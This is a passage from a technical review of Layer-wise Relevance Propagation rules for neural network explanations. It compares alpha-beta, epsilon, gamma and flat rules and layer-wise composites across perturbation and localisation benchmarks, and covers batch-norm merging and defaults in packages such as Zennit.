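AOPC = Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) / (L + 1), with k running from 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, the epsilon rule and alpha-2-beta-1 both beat sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the network's filters. The epsilon rule scored slightly higher than alpha-2-beta-1. Samek and colleagues expected the two to perform similarly with tuned parameters. They tried only one value of β, so the experiment can't show which β is best.

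### The area between two curves

A ranking should also put the unimportant regions last. To test both ends of the ranking, one can run the procedure twice, once starting with the most relevant regions and once with the least relevant. The second curve should stay high for as long as possible. The area between the two curves measures the ranking's quality.

As an example, suppose four patches contribute 5, 3, 2 and 0 to a score of 10, and blurring a patch removes exactly its contribution. A heatmap that ranks them correctly gives these scores:

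| Patches blurred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Most relevant first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The average difference is 3.2, or 0.32 of the original score. Reversing the ranking swaps the two curves and gives −0.32, so random rankings average zero.

The best possible result depends on the image. If all four patches contributed 2.5, every ranking would give zero, and if one patch contributed the full 10, the best ranking would give 0.6. A value of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that a heatmap is 40% correct, and values from different networks or sets of photographs are not directly comparable. The test also uses only the order of the patches, so two settings can get the same result while assigning very different amounts of relevance.

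### Both common settings on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri applied each rule throughout VGG-16 except in the max-pooling layers, which they treated the same way under every rule. They ranked 16-by-16-pixel patches by total relevance and blurred them both from highest to lowest and from lowest to highest. On separate photographs of cats and dogs, they measured the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal.

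| Rule | Area between the curves | Share of relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.053 | 0.736 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.431 | 0.816 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1, repaired | 0.431 | 0.855 |
| Activity-dependent rule, β from −1 to 0 | 0.419 | 0.785 |
| Sinkhorn propagation, λ = 1 | 0.427 | 0.820 |
| Random heatmap | −0.001 | 0.577 |

The two common settings scored the same on the perturbation test. The mean difference between their scores on the same photograph was 0.000 ± 0.003, so the tie is not just a result of rounding. For this network and this test, adding negative relevance made the ranking of patches neither better nor worse.

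The basic rule was barely better than chance. It seems fair to judge it by the total relevance in each patch, although one could object that the patches were too coarse for it, since its positive and negative values largely cancel within a patch. If a heatmap is supposed to divide the score among the pixels, the relevance in a patch should add up to that patch's share.

Alpha-2-beta-1 had a modest lead on localisation. The random heatmap scored 0.577 because the animals filled more than half of the image on average. Alpha-1-beta-0 closed 57% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1, and alpha-2-beta-1 closed 66%. The cancellation that makes the positive part of a heatmap sparser may have removed some relevance from the background. However, the measure uses absolute values, so it also counts negative relevance on the animal as a success and cannot show whether alpha-2-beta-1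 got the signs right.

### Why correct relevance can lie outside the object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) defines two localisation scores. Mass accuracy is the relevance inside the object's outline divided by the total relevance, after converting the heatmap to non-negative values. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

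Mass accuracy and rank accuracy can disagree. Suppose three object pixels have relevances of 7, 1 and 1, and three background pixels have 2, 2 and 0. Mass accuracy is 9/13, or 0.69. Rank accuracy is 1/3, because two of the three highest values are in the background.

An older measure, intersection over union (IoU), keeps only the heatmap pixels above a threshold. It then divides the number of kept pixels that lie on the object by the total number of pixels that are kept, on the object, or both. A heatmap that marks only a cat's ears gets a low IoU, even if the classifier uses only the ears. Mass accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't require relevance to cover the whole object.

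All three measures depend on the assumption that the classifier bases its decision on the object, but image classifiers often use the surroundings as well. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that found a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. An accurate heatmap for the sheep mistake has to mark the grass. Likewise, an accurate heatmap for the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would mark the tag and get a poor localisation score.

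Even when the background isn't misleading, a classifier may rely on the absence of something. For example, the blank space on the left of a handwritten 3 helps distinguish it from an 8. In the original LRP experiments, flipping the most relevant blank pixels around a 3 made the network classify it as an 8. A test that counts relevance as correct only on the pen strokes would have marked the relevance on those pixels as an error.

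### Three configurations on chest X-rays

Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, compared three alpha-beta configurations: alpha-1-beta-0, alpha-2-beta-1, and alpha-2-beta-1 with the zB rule at the pixels. They trained two small networks, each with two convolutional layers, on 64-by-64-pixel images. One distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs, and the other also recognised COVID-19. Both classified about 95% of images correctly.

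The study measured the IoU between each thresholded heatmap and hand-drawn outlines of the lungs. Each cell below gives the mean IoU at a threshold of 0.5, then at 0.7. The last column gives results for the z-plus rule, which the study describes as equivalent to alpha-1-beta-0.

| Task | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Alpha-2-beta-1 | Alpha-2-beta-1 with zB | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, two-class network | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.54 | 0.57, 0.55 |
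| Pneumonia, three-class network | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.52 |
| COVID-19 with pneumonia | 0.64, 0.57 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.63 |
| COVID-19 without pneumonia | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.76 |

Alpha-2-beta-1 matched or beat alpha-1-beta-0 in every row. The z-plus rule also beat alpha-1-beta-0, by up to 0.06, although the two should give the same heatmap. A different treatment of biases could explain this. Whatever the cause, an implementation detail mattered almost as much as the choice of β, whose largest effect was 0.10. Alpha-2-beta-1 beat z-plus by at most 0.05.

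The way the study prepared the heatmaps makes the comparison even harder to interpret. It converted them to greyscale and rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. If relevances range from −1 to 1, this rescaling gives a pixel with no relevance a value of 0.5, which passes the lower threshold. A signed heatmap can then select much of the image, and selecting the whole image gives an IoU equal to the lungs' share of it. Seven of the sixteen variants had exactly 0.77 and 0.76 for COVID-19 without pneumonia, which would be surprising if the measure responded to the details of each heatmap.

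Hathalia and colleagues preferred the positive-only heatmaps when comparing them by eye. In a pneumonia case, alpha-1-beta-0 concentrated on the cloudy area in the lower lung, while alpha-2-beta-1 produced red and blue speckles across both lungs. This is consistent with the IoU figures, because the outlines enclosed the whole lungs rather than just the diseased tissue, so speckles anywhere in the lungs counted as correct. The study gives little reason to prefer either setting, because the visual comparison drew on only 13 X-rays and the researchers did no significance tests.

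### Graphs in which the relevant nodes are known

One way to avoid guessing what a classifier should use is to generate the data. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, did this for graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected nodes, such as interacting proteins. Each artificial graph had 8 to 12 nodes with one number per node. Only certain nodes determined the correct label:

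- a single node (the "needle");
- a central node and its neighbours (the "hub");
- a connected group of five nodes (the "pathway");
- a chain of five nodes with increasing weights (the "cascade").

The study trained a network with three graph layers for each type and applied four LRP rules to the same trained network. The table gives the share of absolute relevance on the nodes that determined the label. The study does not give the values of α and β, only the condition that they differ by 1.

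| Rule | Needle | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gamma | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Alpha-beta | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Z-plus | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In the hub, pathway and cascade graphs, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a correct node first, while the alpha-beta and z-plus rules did so only 60% to 64% of the time. For pathways and cascades, the share of relevance that z-plus gave to the correct nodes was not far above the 0.42 that an even spread over all 12 nodes would give.

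This is the opposite of the result on VGG-16, where the positive-only rule did far better than the basic rule, a close relative of the epsilon rule. One likely reason is depth, since the erratic gradients that spoil the basic rule's heatmaps develop over many layers, and these networks had only a few.

Negative inputs are probably another reason the success rate was not far above one half. About half of the graphs carried their signal as strongly negative numbers, and the study's z-plus rule sets negative inputs to zero before dividing the relevance, so the correct nodes in those graphs could receive little or none of it. A rule that sorts by the sign of the contribution would not have this problem. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid the z-plus rule on signed inputs, but weak evidence about image classifiers, whose hidden activations are often non-negative.

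The result here also depends on the measure. In the hub graphs, the alpha-beta rule put 84% of its absolute relevance on the correct nodes but only 59% of its positive relevance, so much of the relevance it assigned to those nodes must have been negative.

Such tests can count accurate relevance as wrong when the network has not learned the task, because the network may be using nodes other than the ones that determine the label. This may partly explain the needle results, where all four rules did badly but the network was right only 80% of the time. In a separate comparison of explanation methods, the network for this task made no errors on the test graphs, and the epsilon rule put 65% of its relevance on the correct node, compared with 16% in the needle results.

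### Rendered scenes with questions

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, applies the same idea to images. It contains 10,000 computer-rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the relevance is expected to fall on the sphere's pixels. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex, for which the relevant objects can be defined in several ways.

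This design has several advantages over photographs. The background is the same everywhere, so the classifier can't use it to infer the answer, as it might use grass to identify a cow. The test doesn't alter the images. Because the scene contains other objects, a heatmap that marks everything that stands out will score poorly when the question concerns only one of them.

The benchmark gives less direct guidance on choosing α and β. Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods, including LRP, and reported each one with its best-performing variant and its best way of combining the colour channels. Someone who has to pick a setting without knowing the correct answer can't rely on getting the same result.

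A rule that succeeds on CLEVR-XAI could still fail to tell classes apart in an ordinary classifier. The question in CLEVR-XAI changes the network's activations, so even alpha-1-beta-0 uses different shares for different questions, whereas in VGG-16 its shares are the same for every class.

### Objections to the tests

Perturbation tests give the classifier images unlike any it saw in training. The score may fall because a photograph with dozens of noisy or blurred squares looks strange, even if the squares covered no important evidence. Samek and colleagues chose random values to avoid favouring one way of removing information, but this doesn't make the images more natural.

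Their own results suggest that unfamiliar images can affect how methods rank. When they tested one scene classifier on two collections of photographs, sensitivity analysis did better than random at first on the collection that the classifier was trained on, and worse than random on the other. They attribute this to the second collection lying outside the range of the training data. The experiment shows that a method's rank can depend on the data, but it does not measure the effect of altering the images, because the two collections already differed before any alteration.

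One remedy is to retrain the classifier on images without their most relevant pixels and measure how much accuracy it loses. The altered images then resemble its training data, but the test evaluates a new classifier, which may have learned to use evidence that the original did not use.

Even if the altered images look natural, relevance also matches the effect of removal only roughly when one piece of evidence can replace another. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 10 if it detects at least one wheel, and the photograph shows two. Giving each wheel a relevance of 5 is reasonable, but blurring one wheel leaves the score at 10, and then blurring the other reduces it to 0.

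A heatmap can do well on these tests just by covering the object, and this is the most important objection to using them to compare α and β. Gibaru and Nyiri raise it about their own perturbation results. Blurring the object usually lowers the score of its class, so an outline drawn by someone who has never seen the classifier would probably do well on both perturbation and localisation tests. Samek and colleagues point out that such an outline doesn't explain a decision, because it doesn't show which parts of the object mattered.

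A heatmap that ignores the explained class can benefit in the same way. On VGG-16, both common settings did well even though their rankings hardly depended on the class. The basic rule's ranking depended on the class more, but its result was close to chance. Arras and colleagues partly defend similar heatmaps, arguing that they are to be expected because a classifier detects the same features whatever the class and separates the classes only at the end. This argument is less convincing when a photograph contains both a zebra and an elephant, because the evidence for each is in a different place.

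### How far the rankings carry over

On VGG-16, there is good evidence that both common settings rank patches better than the basic rule, and no sign that either ranks them better than the other. The localisation result favours alpha-2-beta-1, but it supports that setting only if the classifier relies on the animal.

The rules rank differently on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values take both signs. Gibaru and Nyiri measured an area of 0.216 there for both repaired alpha-1-beta-0 and the basic rule. The activity-dependent rule, which had been slightly behind both common settings on VGG-16, reached 0.249, the highest of the rules they tested. When they blurred all but the 10% of pixels with the most relevance, the network still recognised 47% of the photographs with the activity-dependent rule and 41% with alpha-1-beta-0.

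A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to a different kind of network, and it is safer to repeat the test on the network being explained. Iwana and colleagues explained the second most probable class as well as the first, which makes the test more demanding because a setting can no longer do well just by marking the most prominent object.

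## Using different rules in different layers

On VGG-16, the basic rule produces noisy heatmaps, while the two common alpha-beta settings produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the class. The noise builds up over many layers, but much of the difference between classes probably disappears in the few dense (fully connected) layers near the output, so a composite uses different rules in different layers.

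*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual pattern, which uses the epsilon rule with a tiny ε in the dense layers, an alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and often a separate rule at the pixels. Researchers had settled on this pattern by looking at heatmaps, and the study aimed to measure whether it helps.

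### The reason for each placement

In the dense layers, the epsilon rule keeps the balance of positive and negative evidence that separates one class from another. Suppose one neuron detects stripes and another detects a trunk, and both have an activation of 4. The "zebra" logit weights them by 2 and −1, and the "elephant" logit weights them by −1 and 2. With a negligible ε, each detector's relevance equals its contribution to the explained logit, so the stripe detector gets 8 and the trunk detector −4 for "zebra", and the reverse for "elephant".

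If the convolutional layers below use alpha-1-beta-0, the relevance of 8 goes to pixels that excited the stripe detector and the relevance of −4 goes to pixels that excited the trunk detector. A composite can therefore produce blue pixels even with β = 0 in the convolutional layers, because that setting only prevents relevance from changing sign within those layers.

The epsilon rule's usual weakness matters less here because there are only a few dense layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that if the alpha-beta rule is used at the output, a negative logit may flip the signs of the whole heatmap.

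In the convolutional layers, the main problem becomes the erratic gradients that make the basic rule noisy. The alpha-beta rule suppresses these gradients. The gamma rule is a milder alternative because it reduces the weight of inhibition without fixing it in advance.

At the pixels, where zero is an arbitrary shade, composites often use the zB rule or the flat rule. The flat rule ignores the pixel values altogether and divides a neuron's relevance equally among the n inputs in its patch:

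R_(i from j) = R_j / n

The flat rule would be useless in a dense layer because it would give every input the same relevance. In a convolutional layer it only blurs the heatmap, because each neuron covers a small patch. Using it in more of the lower layers makes the heatmap coarser. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, Hägele and colleagues did this in a study of tissue images to make the heatmaps easier for investigators to read. That seems sensible, because pathologists care more about cells and groups of cells than about single pixels.

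Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied an extreme version of this composite to a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, using the flat rule in every convolutional and pooling layer of VGG-16. The heatmaps were very coarse, but they still separated the cat from the dog. The flat rule does not depend on what a neuron detects, so the class information must have come from the dense layers. With alpha-1-beta-0 throughout, the heatmaps for the two animals looked almost the same.

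### Composites against uniform rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance falls inside a box drawn around the object. They used two networks:

- CaffeNet, on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, a collection in which one photograph can show several classes. Each class in a photograph counted separately, which gave about 15,000 measurements.
- VGG-16, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each labelled with a single class.

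The heatmaps always explained the correct class, whether or not the network had predicted it.

The plain score is the share of positive relevance inside the box. The weighted score divides this share by the box's share of the image, which gives small objects more influence. If a box covers 20% of the image and holds half the positive relevance, the plain score is 0.5 and the weighted score is 2.5. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives a weighted score of 1.

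A localisation test is only fair if the network relies on the object to make its prediction. To check this, the researchers covered either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with average colours. Covering the box lowered the logit more than covering the background on both collections, especially for small objects. This supports the view that the network relies on the object on average, though individual predictions may still depend on the background.

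| Configuration | Pascal VOC, weighted | Pascal VOC, plain | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule throughout | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 throughout | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 throughout | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| Composite with alpha-1-beta-0 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite with alpha-2-beta-1 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
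| Composite with alpha-1-beta-0, flat at the pixels | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite with alpha-2-beta-1, flat at the pixels | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Even spread | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

The published table with the ImageNet figures labels two rows as uniform alpha-2-beta-1 and has no row for the composite with alpha-2-beta-1 and no flat rule. The row with 1.80 is probably that composite, because its plain score is close to those of the alpha-1-beta-0 composites and the paper reports that composites consistently did better.

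On Pascal VOC, every composite clearly beat every uniform rule. The basic rule also beat both uniform alpha-beta settings there, which fits the class-based explanation. If a photograph shows a dog and a sofa, each class needs a different heatmap, and a rule that marks both objects for either class puts some of the relevance in the wrong object's bounding box. CaffeNet is also shallower than VGG-16, so the basic rule's noise has fewer layers in which to build up.

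The ImageNet result is weaker. With alpha-1-beta-0, switching to a composite raised the weighted score from 1.61 to 1.70 but lowered the plain score from 0.699 to 0.690. The composite did better on small objects, raising the plain score from 0.306 to 0.347 for boxes covering at most a quarter of the image. Guided backpropagation had a plain score of 0.710 over all box sizes, almost the highest, although its heatmaps barely depend on the class. Photographs with one labelled object are therefore a poor test of the main advantage composites are supposed to have.

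Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning the rule's parameters. This holds on Pascal VOC, but on ImageNet the two choices mattered about equally. Switching to a composite raised the weighted score there by about 0.10 for either setting. Within the composite, choosing alpha-2-beta-1 over alpha-1-beta-0 raised it by 0.09, or by 0.20 with the flat rule.

Using alpha-2-beta-1 in the convolutional layers gave the higher weighted score on both collections when the flat rule was applied at the pixels. Without the flat rule, alpha-1-beta-0 scored higher on Pascal VOC. This may be because the flat rule spreads relevance over overlapping patches, so scattered red and blue spots in the background cancel. The score counts only positive relevance, so the cancellation raises it, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining blue pixels are really evidence against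 the class.

### Merging batch normalisation first

Many networks have a further kind of layer that can spoil an explanation. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's total to keep training stable. In a trained network it is a fixed calculation:

output = s · (z_j − m) + t

Here m is an average recorded during training, s is a scale factor, and t is a learned shift. Since this step is linear, software can merge it into the preceding layer. The merged layer has weights s · w_ij and bias s · (b_j − m) + t, and the network computes the same scores as before.

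However, merging the layers can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 6, 2 and −4, and batch normalisation follows with s = −1, m = 0 and t = 6. The total of 4 becomes an output of 2. If the software passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged, alpha-1-beta-0 gives the inputs 0.75, 0.25 and 0 per unit of relevance. But the scale factor is negative, so the first two inputs lowered the output. After merging, the contributions are −6, −2 and 4, and only the third input gets relevance.

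Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured the effect of merging on four networks, using photographs from 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. DenseNet-121 benefited most. Its perturbation score rose from 0.26 to 0.33 for the composite with alpha-1-beta-0, and from 0.25 to 0.33 for the one with alpha-2-beta-1. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the scores rose by at most 0.03. DenseNet-121's normalisation comes before the ReLU, so the researchers had to swap the two and adjust the ReLU's threshold before merging.

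On EfficientNet-B0, merging worsened the perturbation score of the alpha-2-beta-1 composite from 0.29 to 0.20, but slightly improved the score of the alpha-1-beta-0 composite. Pahde and colleagues take this as a sign that alpha-2-beta-1 suits that network poorly.

The study also compares the two settings within composites that use the epsilon rule in the dense layers and no special rule at the pixels. Each cell shows the results after merging, first for alpha-1-beta-0 and then for alpha-2-beta-1.

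| Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation score (higher is better) | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Sparseness | 0.62, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.66, 0.81 |
| Share of relevance in the object's box | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.73 | 0.77, 0.81 |
| Share of top-ranked pixels in the box | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.71 |
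| Change after small changes to the image | 0.21, 0.34 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.21, 0.49 | 0.19, 0.28 |
| Similarity to the heatmap for a random class | 0.54, 0.66 | 0.70, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.48, 0.44 |

Alpha-2-beta-1 gave sparser heatmaps on all four networks. This result is better evidence than the earlier comparisons by eye, at least for composites. Alpha-2-beta-1 was also less stable on all four networks, with changes 1.5 to 2.3 times as large. Neither setting was consistently better on the perturbation test.

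The two localisation measures disagree on three of the networks. Alpha-2-beta-1 put more of its relevance in the box, but fewer of its top-ranked pixels were there. A sparse heatmap could easily produce this pattern. It concentrates relevance on a few of the object's pixels and leaves the others near zero, so background pixels with slight relevance outrank much of the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' score measures the amount of relevance, which may partly explain why alpha-2-beta-1 did well on it.

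The last row supports using the epsilon rule in the dense layers. The similarity between classes was 0.89 to 1.00 with excitation backpropagation, which amounts to alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer, and 0.44 to 0.70 with the composites. The similarity fell even in ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121, whose only dense layer is the output layer, so a large improvement does not require several dense layers.

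### Searching for the best rule in each layer

Pahde and colleagues also searched for good settings on VGG-13, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-16, instead of accepting the usual pattern. They divided its layers into four groups: lower, middle and upper convolutional layers, and dense layers. Each group used the gamma rule with one of six values of γ from 0 to 10. Trying every combination, with and without merging, gave 2,592 configurations.

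The search varied γ rather than α and β, but it covers a similar range of rules, from the basic rule at γ = 0 to nearly alpha-1-beta-0 at γ = 10. The results largely fit the usual composite. High γ in the lower convolutional layers did well on all the measures and reduced noise. Stability depended mainly on γ in those layers, and class dependence mainly on γ in the dense layers.

The perturbation test, localisation and sparseness each had a different best configuration, and these configurations produced different heatmaps. Anyone who runs such a search still has to decide which property matters.

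### Defaults in current software

Most users use these rules through a software package. Zennit, a package for PyTorch networks, provides the alpha-beta rule, which defaults to α = 2 and β = 1. The two are separate arguments, so a user who changes one must also change the other.

Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* includes a table of ready-made composites, all of which use the epsilon rule in the dense layers, with ε = 0.000001 by default.

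| Composite | Convolutional layers | First layer |
|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | alpha-1-beta-0 | no special rule |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | alpha-1-beta-0 | flat |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | alpha-2-beta-1 | no special rule |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | alpha-2-beta-1 | flat |
| EpsilonGammaBox | gamma, γ = 0.25 | zB |

The first four match presets in iNNvestigate, according to Zennit's *Attribution of Neural Networks using PyTorch*. The Julia package RelevancePropagation.jl also includes EpsilonPlusFlat, as documented in *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers*.

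The default ε is so small that the epsilon rule practically matches the basic rule and removes little noise. The default γ of 0.25 is also moderate. At a ReLU neuron without a bias, it gives inhibition less weight than alpha-2-beta-1 does if inhibition is below 62.5% of excitation, and more weight above that. The gamma composite therefore does not always lie between the two alpha-beta composites.

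Zennit divides relevance at residual sums and average-pooling layers in proportion to the contributions, as the basic rule does. This avoids the failures of a uniform alpha-2-beta-1 rule at those layers. Biases take a share of the relevance unless the user sets them to zero for the backward pass. To merge batch normalisation, the user has to supply an extra component.

The zB rule needs the lowest and highest possible pixel values after preprocessing. If preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from pixel values between 0 and 1 and then divides by 0.25, the correct limits are −2 and 2. With limits of 0 and 1, the rule would no longer guarantee non-negative shares. A paper that reports only "LRP with α = 2 and β = 1" therefore omits much of what readers need to reproduce its heatmaps.

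### Transformers and other networks with signed activations

The usual composite was designed for convolutional networks with ReLU neurons. In transformers, hidden values can be positive or negative, so the argument that excitation outweighs inhibition at every active neuron no longer applies. Transformers also contain attention layers, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The alpha-beta rule divides up a sum, so it does not directly apply to a product.

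LXT, a package for explaining transformers, replaces standard operations with versions that compute relevance during the backward pass. LXT's *Drop-in replacements* uses the epsilon rule as its example for linear layers. LXT's *On-the-fly Modifications* also lists a combination of the epsilon rule and a "uniform rule", which divides relevance equally between the factors of a product. As in other composites, the user assigns a rule to each type of layer.

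The epsilon rule's poor record on VGG-16 does not necessarily count against using it so widely. The basic rule was noisy there because it was equivalent to gradient times input, and this equivalence fails in networks with other activation functions and normalisation layers. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is not a transformer but has similar components, Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the two methods. The basic rule had a perturbation score of 0.216 and gradient times input only 0.063.

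One reason for the difference is layer normalisation, which divides a neuron's value by the standard deviation across its layer. The basic rule in this experiment held that standard deviation constant, whereas the gradient reflects how it changes with the input. Since the basic rule also matched repaired alpha-1-beta-0 on this network, the epsilon rule is a reasonable starting point for similar networks.

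The gamma rule is a less certain choice for signed activations because it gave poor results with a large γ on the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. A smaller γ may do better, but testing the value on the network in question is safer than copying it from a convolutional network.

### An alpha that varies with each neuron's activity

A composite uses different rules in different layers, but α can also vary between neurons in the same layer. Gibaru and Nyiri's activity-dependent rule sets each neuron's α to its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. In the perturbation test, this rule did better than repaired alpha-1-beta-0 on ConvNeXt-Tiny but not on VGG-16.

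The rule has no α for the user to choose and conserves relevance, but inhibitory inputs no longer have a fixed meaning. The table shows the messages from a neuron with one excitatory input, one inhibitory input and a relevance of 1. For simplicity, the neuron's activation equals its total.

| Contributions | Largest activation in the layer | Basic rule | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Activity-dependent rule |
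|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −2 | 5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 6, −2 | 40 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 2, −6 | 40 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 | −0.1, 1.1 |

In the second row, the neuron is weakly active compared with its layer, and the rule gives 90% of its relevance to the input that lowered its activation. The only change from the first row is in another neuron's activation, which is enough to make the inhibitory input count as the main evidence for the class.

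In the third row, the same behaviour is an advantage. The neuron's negative value supports the class, so the positive relevance belongs to the inhibitory input. The activity-dependent rule gives both inputs relevance of the same sign as the basic rule does, while alpha-1-beta-0 wrongly assigns all the relevance to the excitatory input.

This may help explain why the rule did better on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where hidden values take both signs, than on VGG-16, where the third row cannot occur after a ReLU. Gibaru and Nyiri did not isolate the cause. One way would be to test a simpler rule that gives all relevance to excitatory inputs when a neuron's value is positive and to inhibitory inputs when it is negative. If that rule did equally well, there would be little reason to make α depend on the size of the activation.

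A second version rescales the activity in each layer so that the lowest value gives α = 0 and the highest gives α = 1. After the researchers blurred all but the most relevant 10% of pixels, ConvNeXt-Tiny still recognised 53% of the photographs with this version and 47% with the first. The proposal therefore replaces the choice of α with a choice of scale, which also needs testing.

On a ReLU network, the rule may be good enough to find the region a classifier used, but it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.
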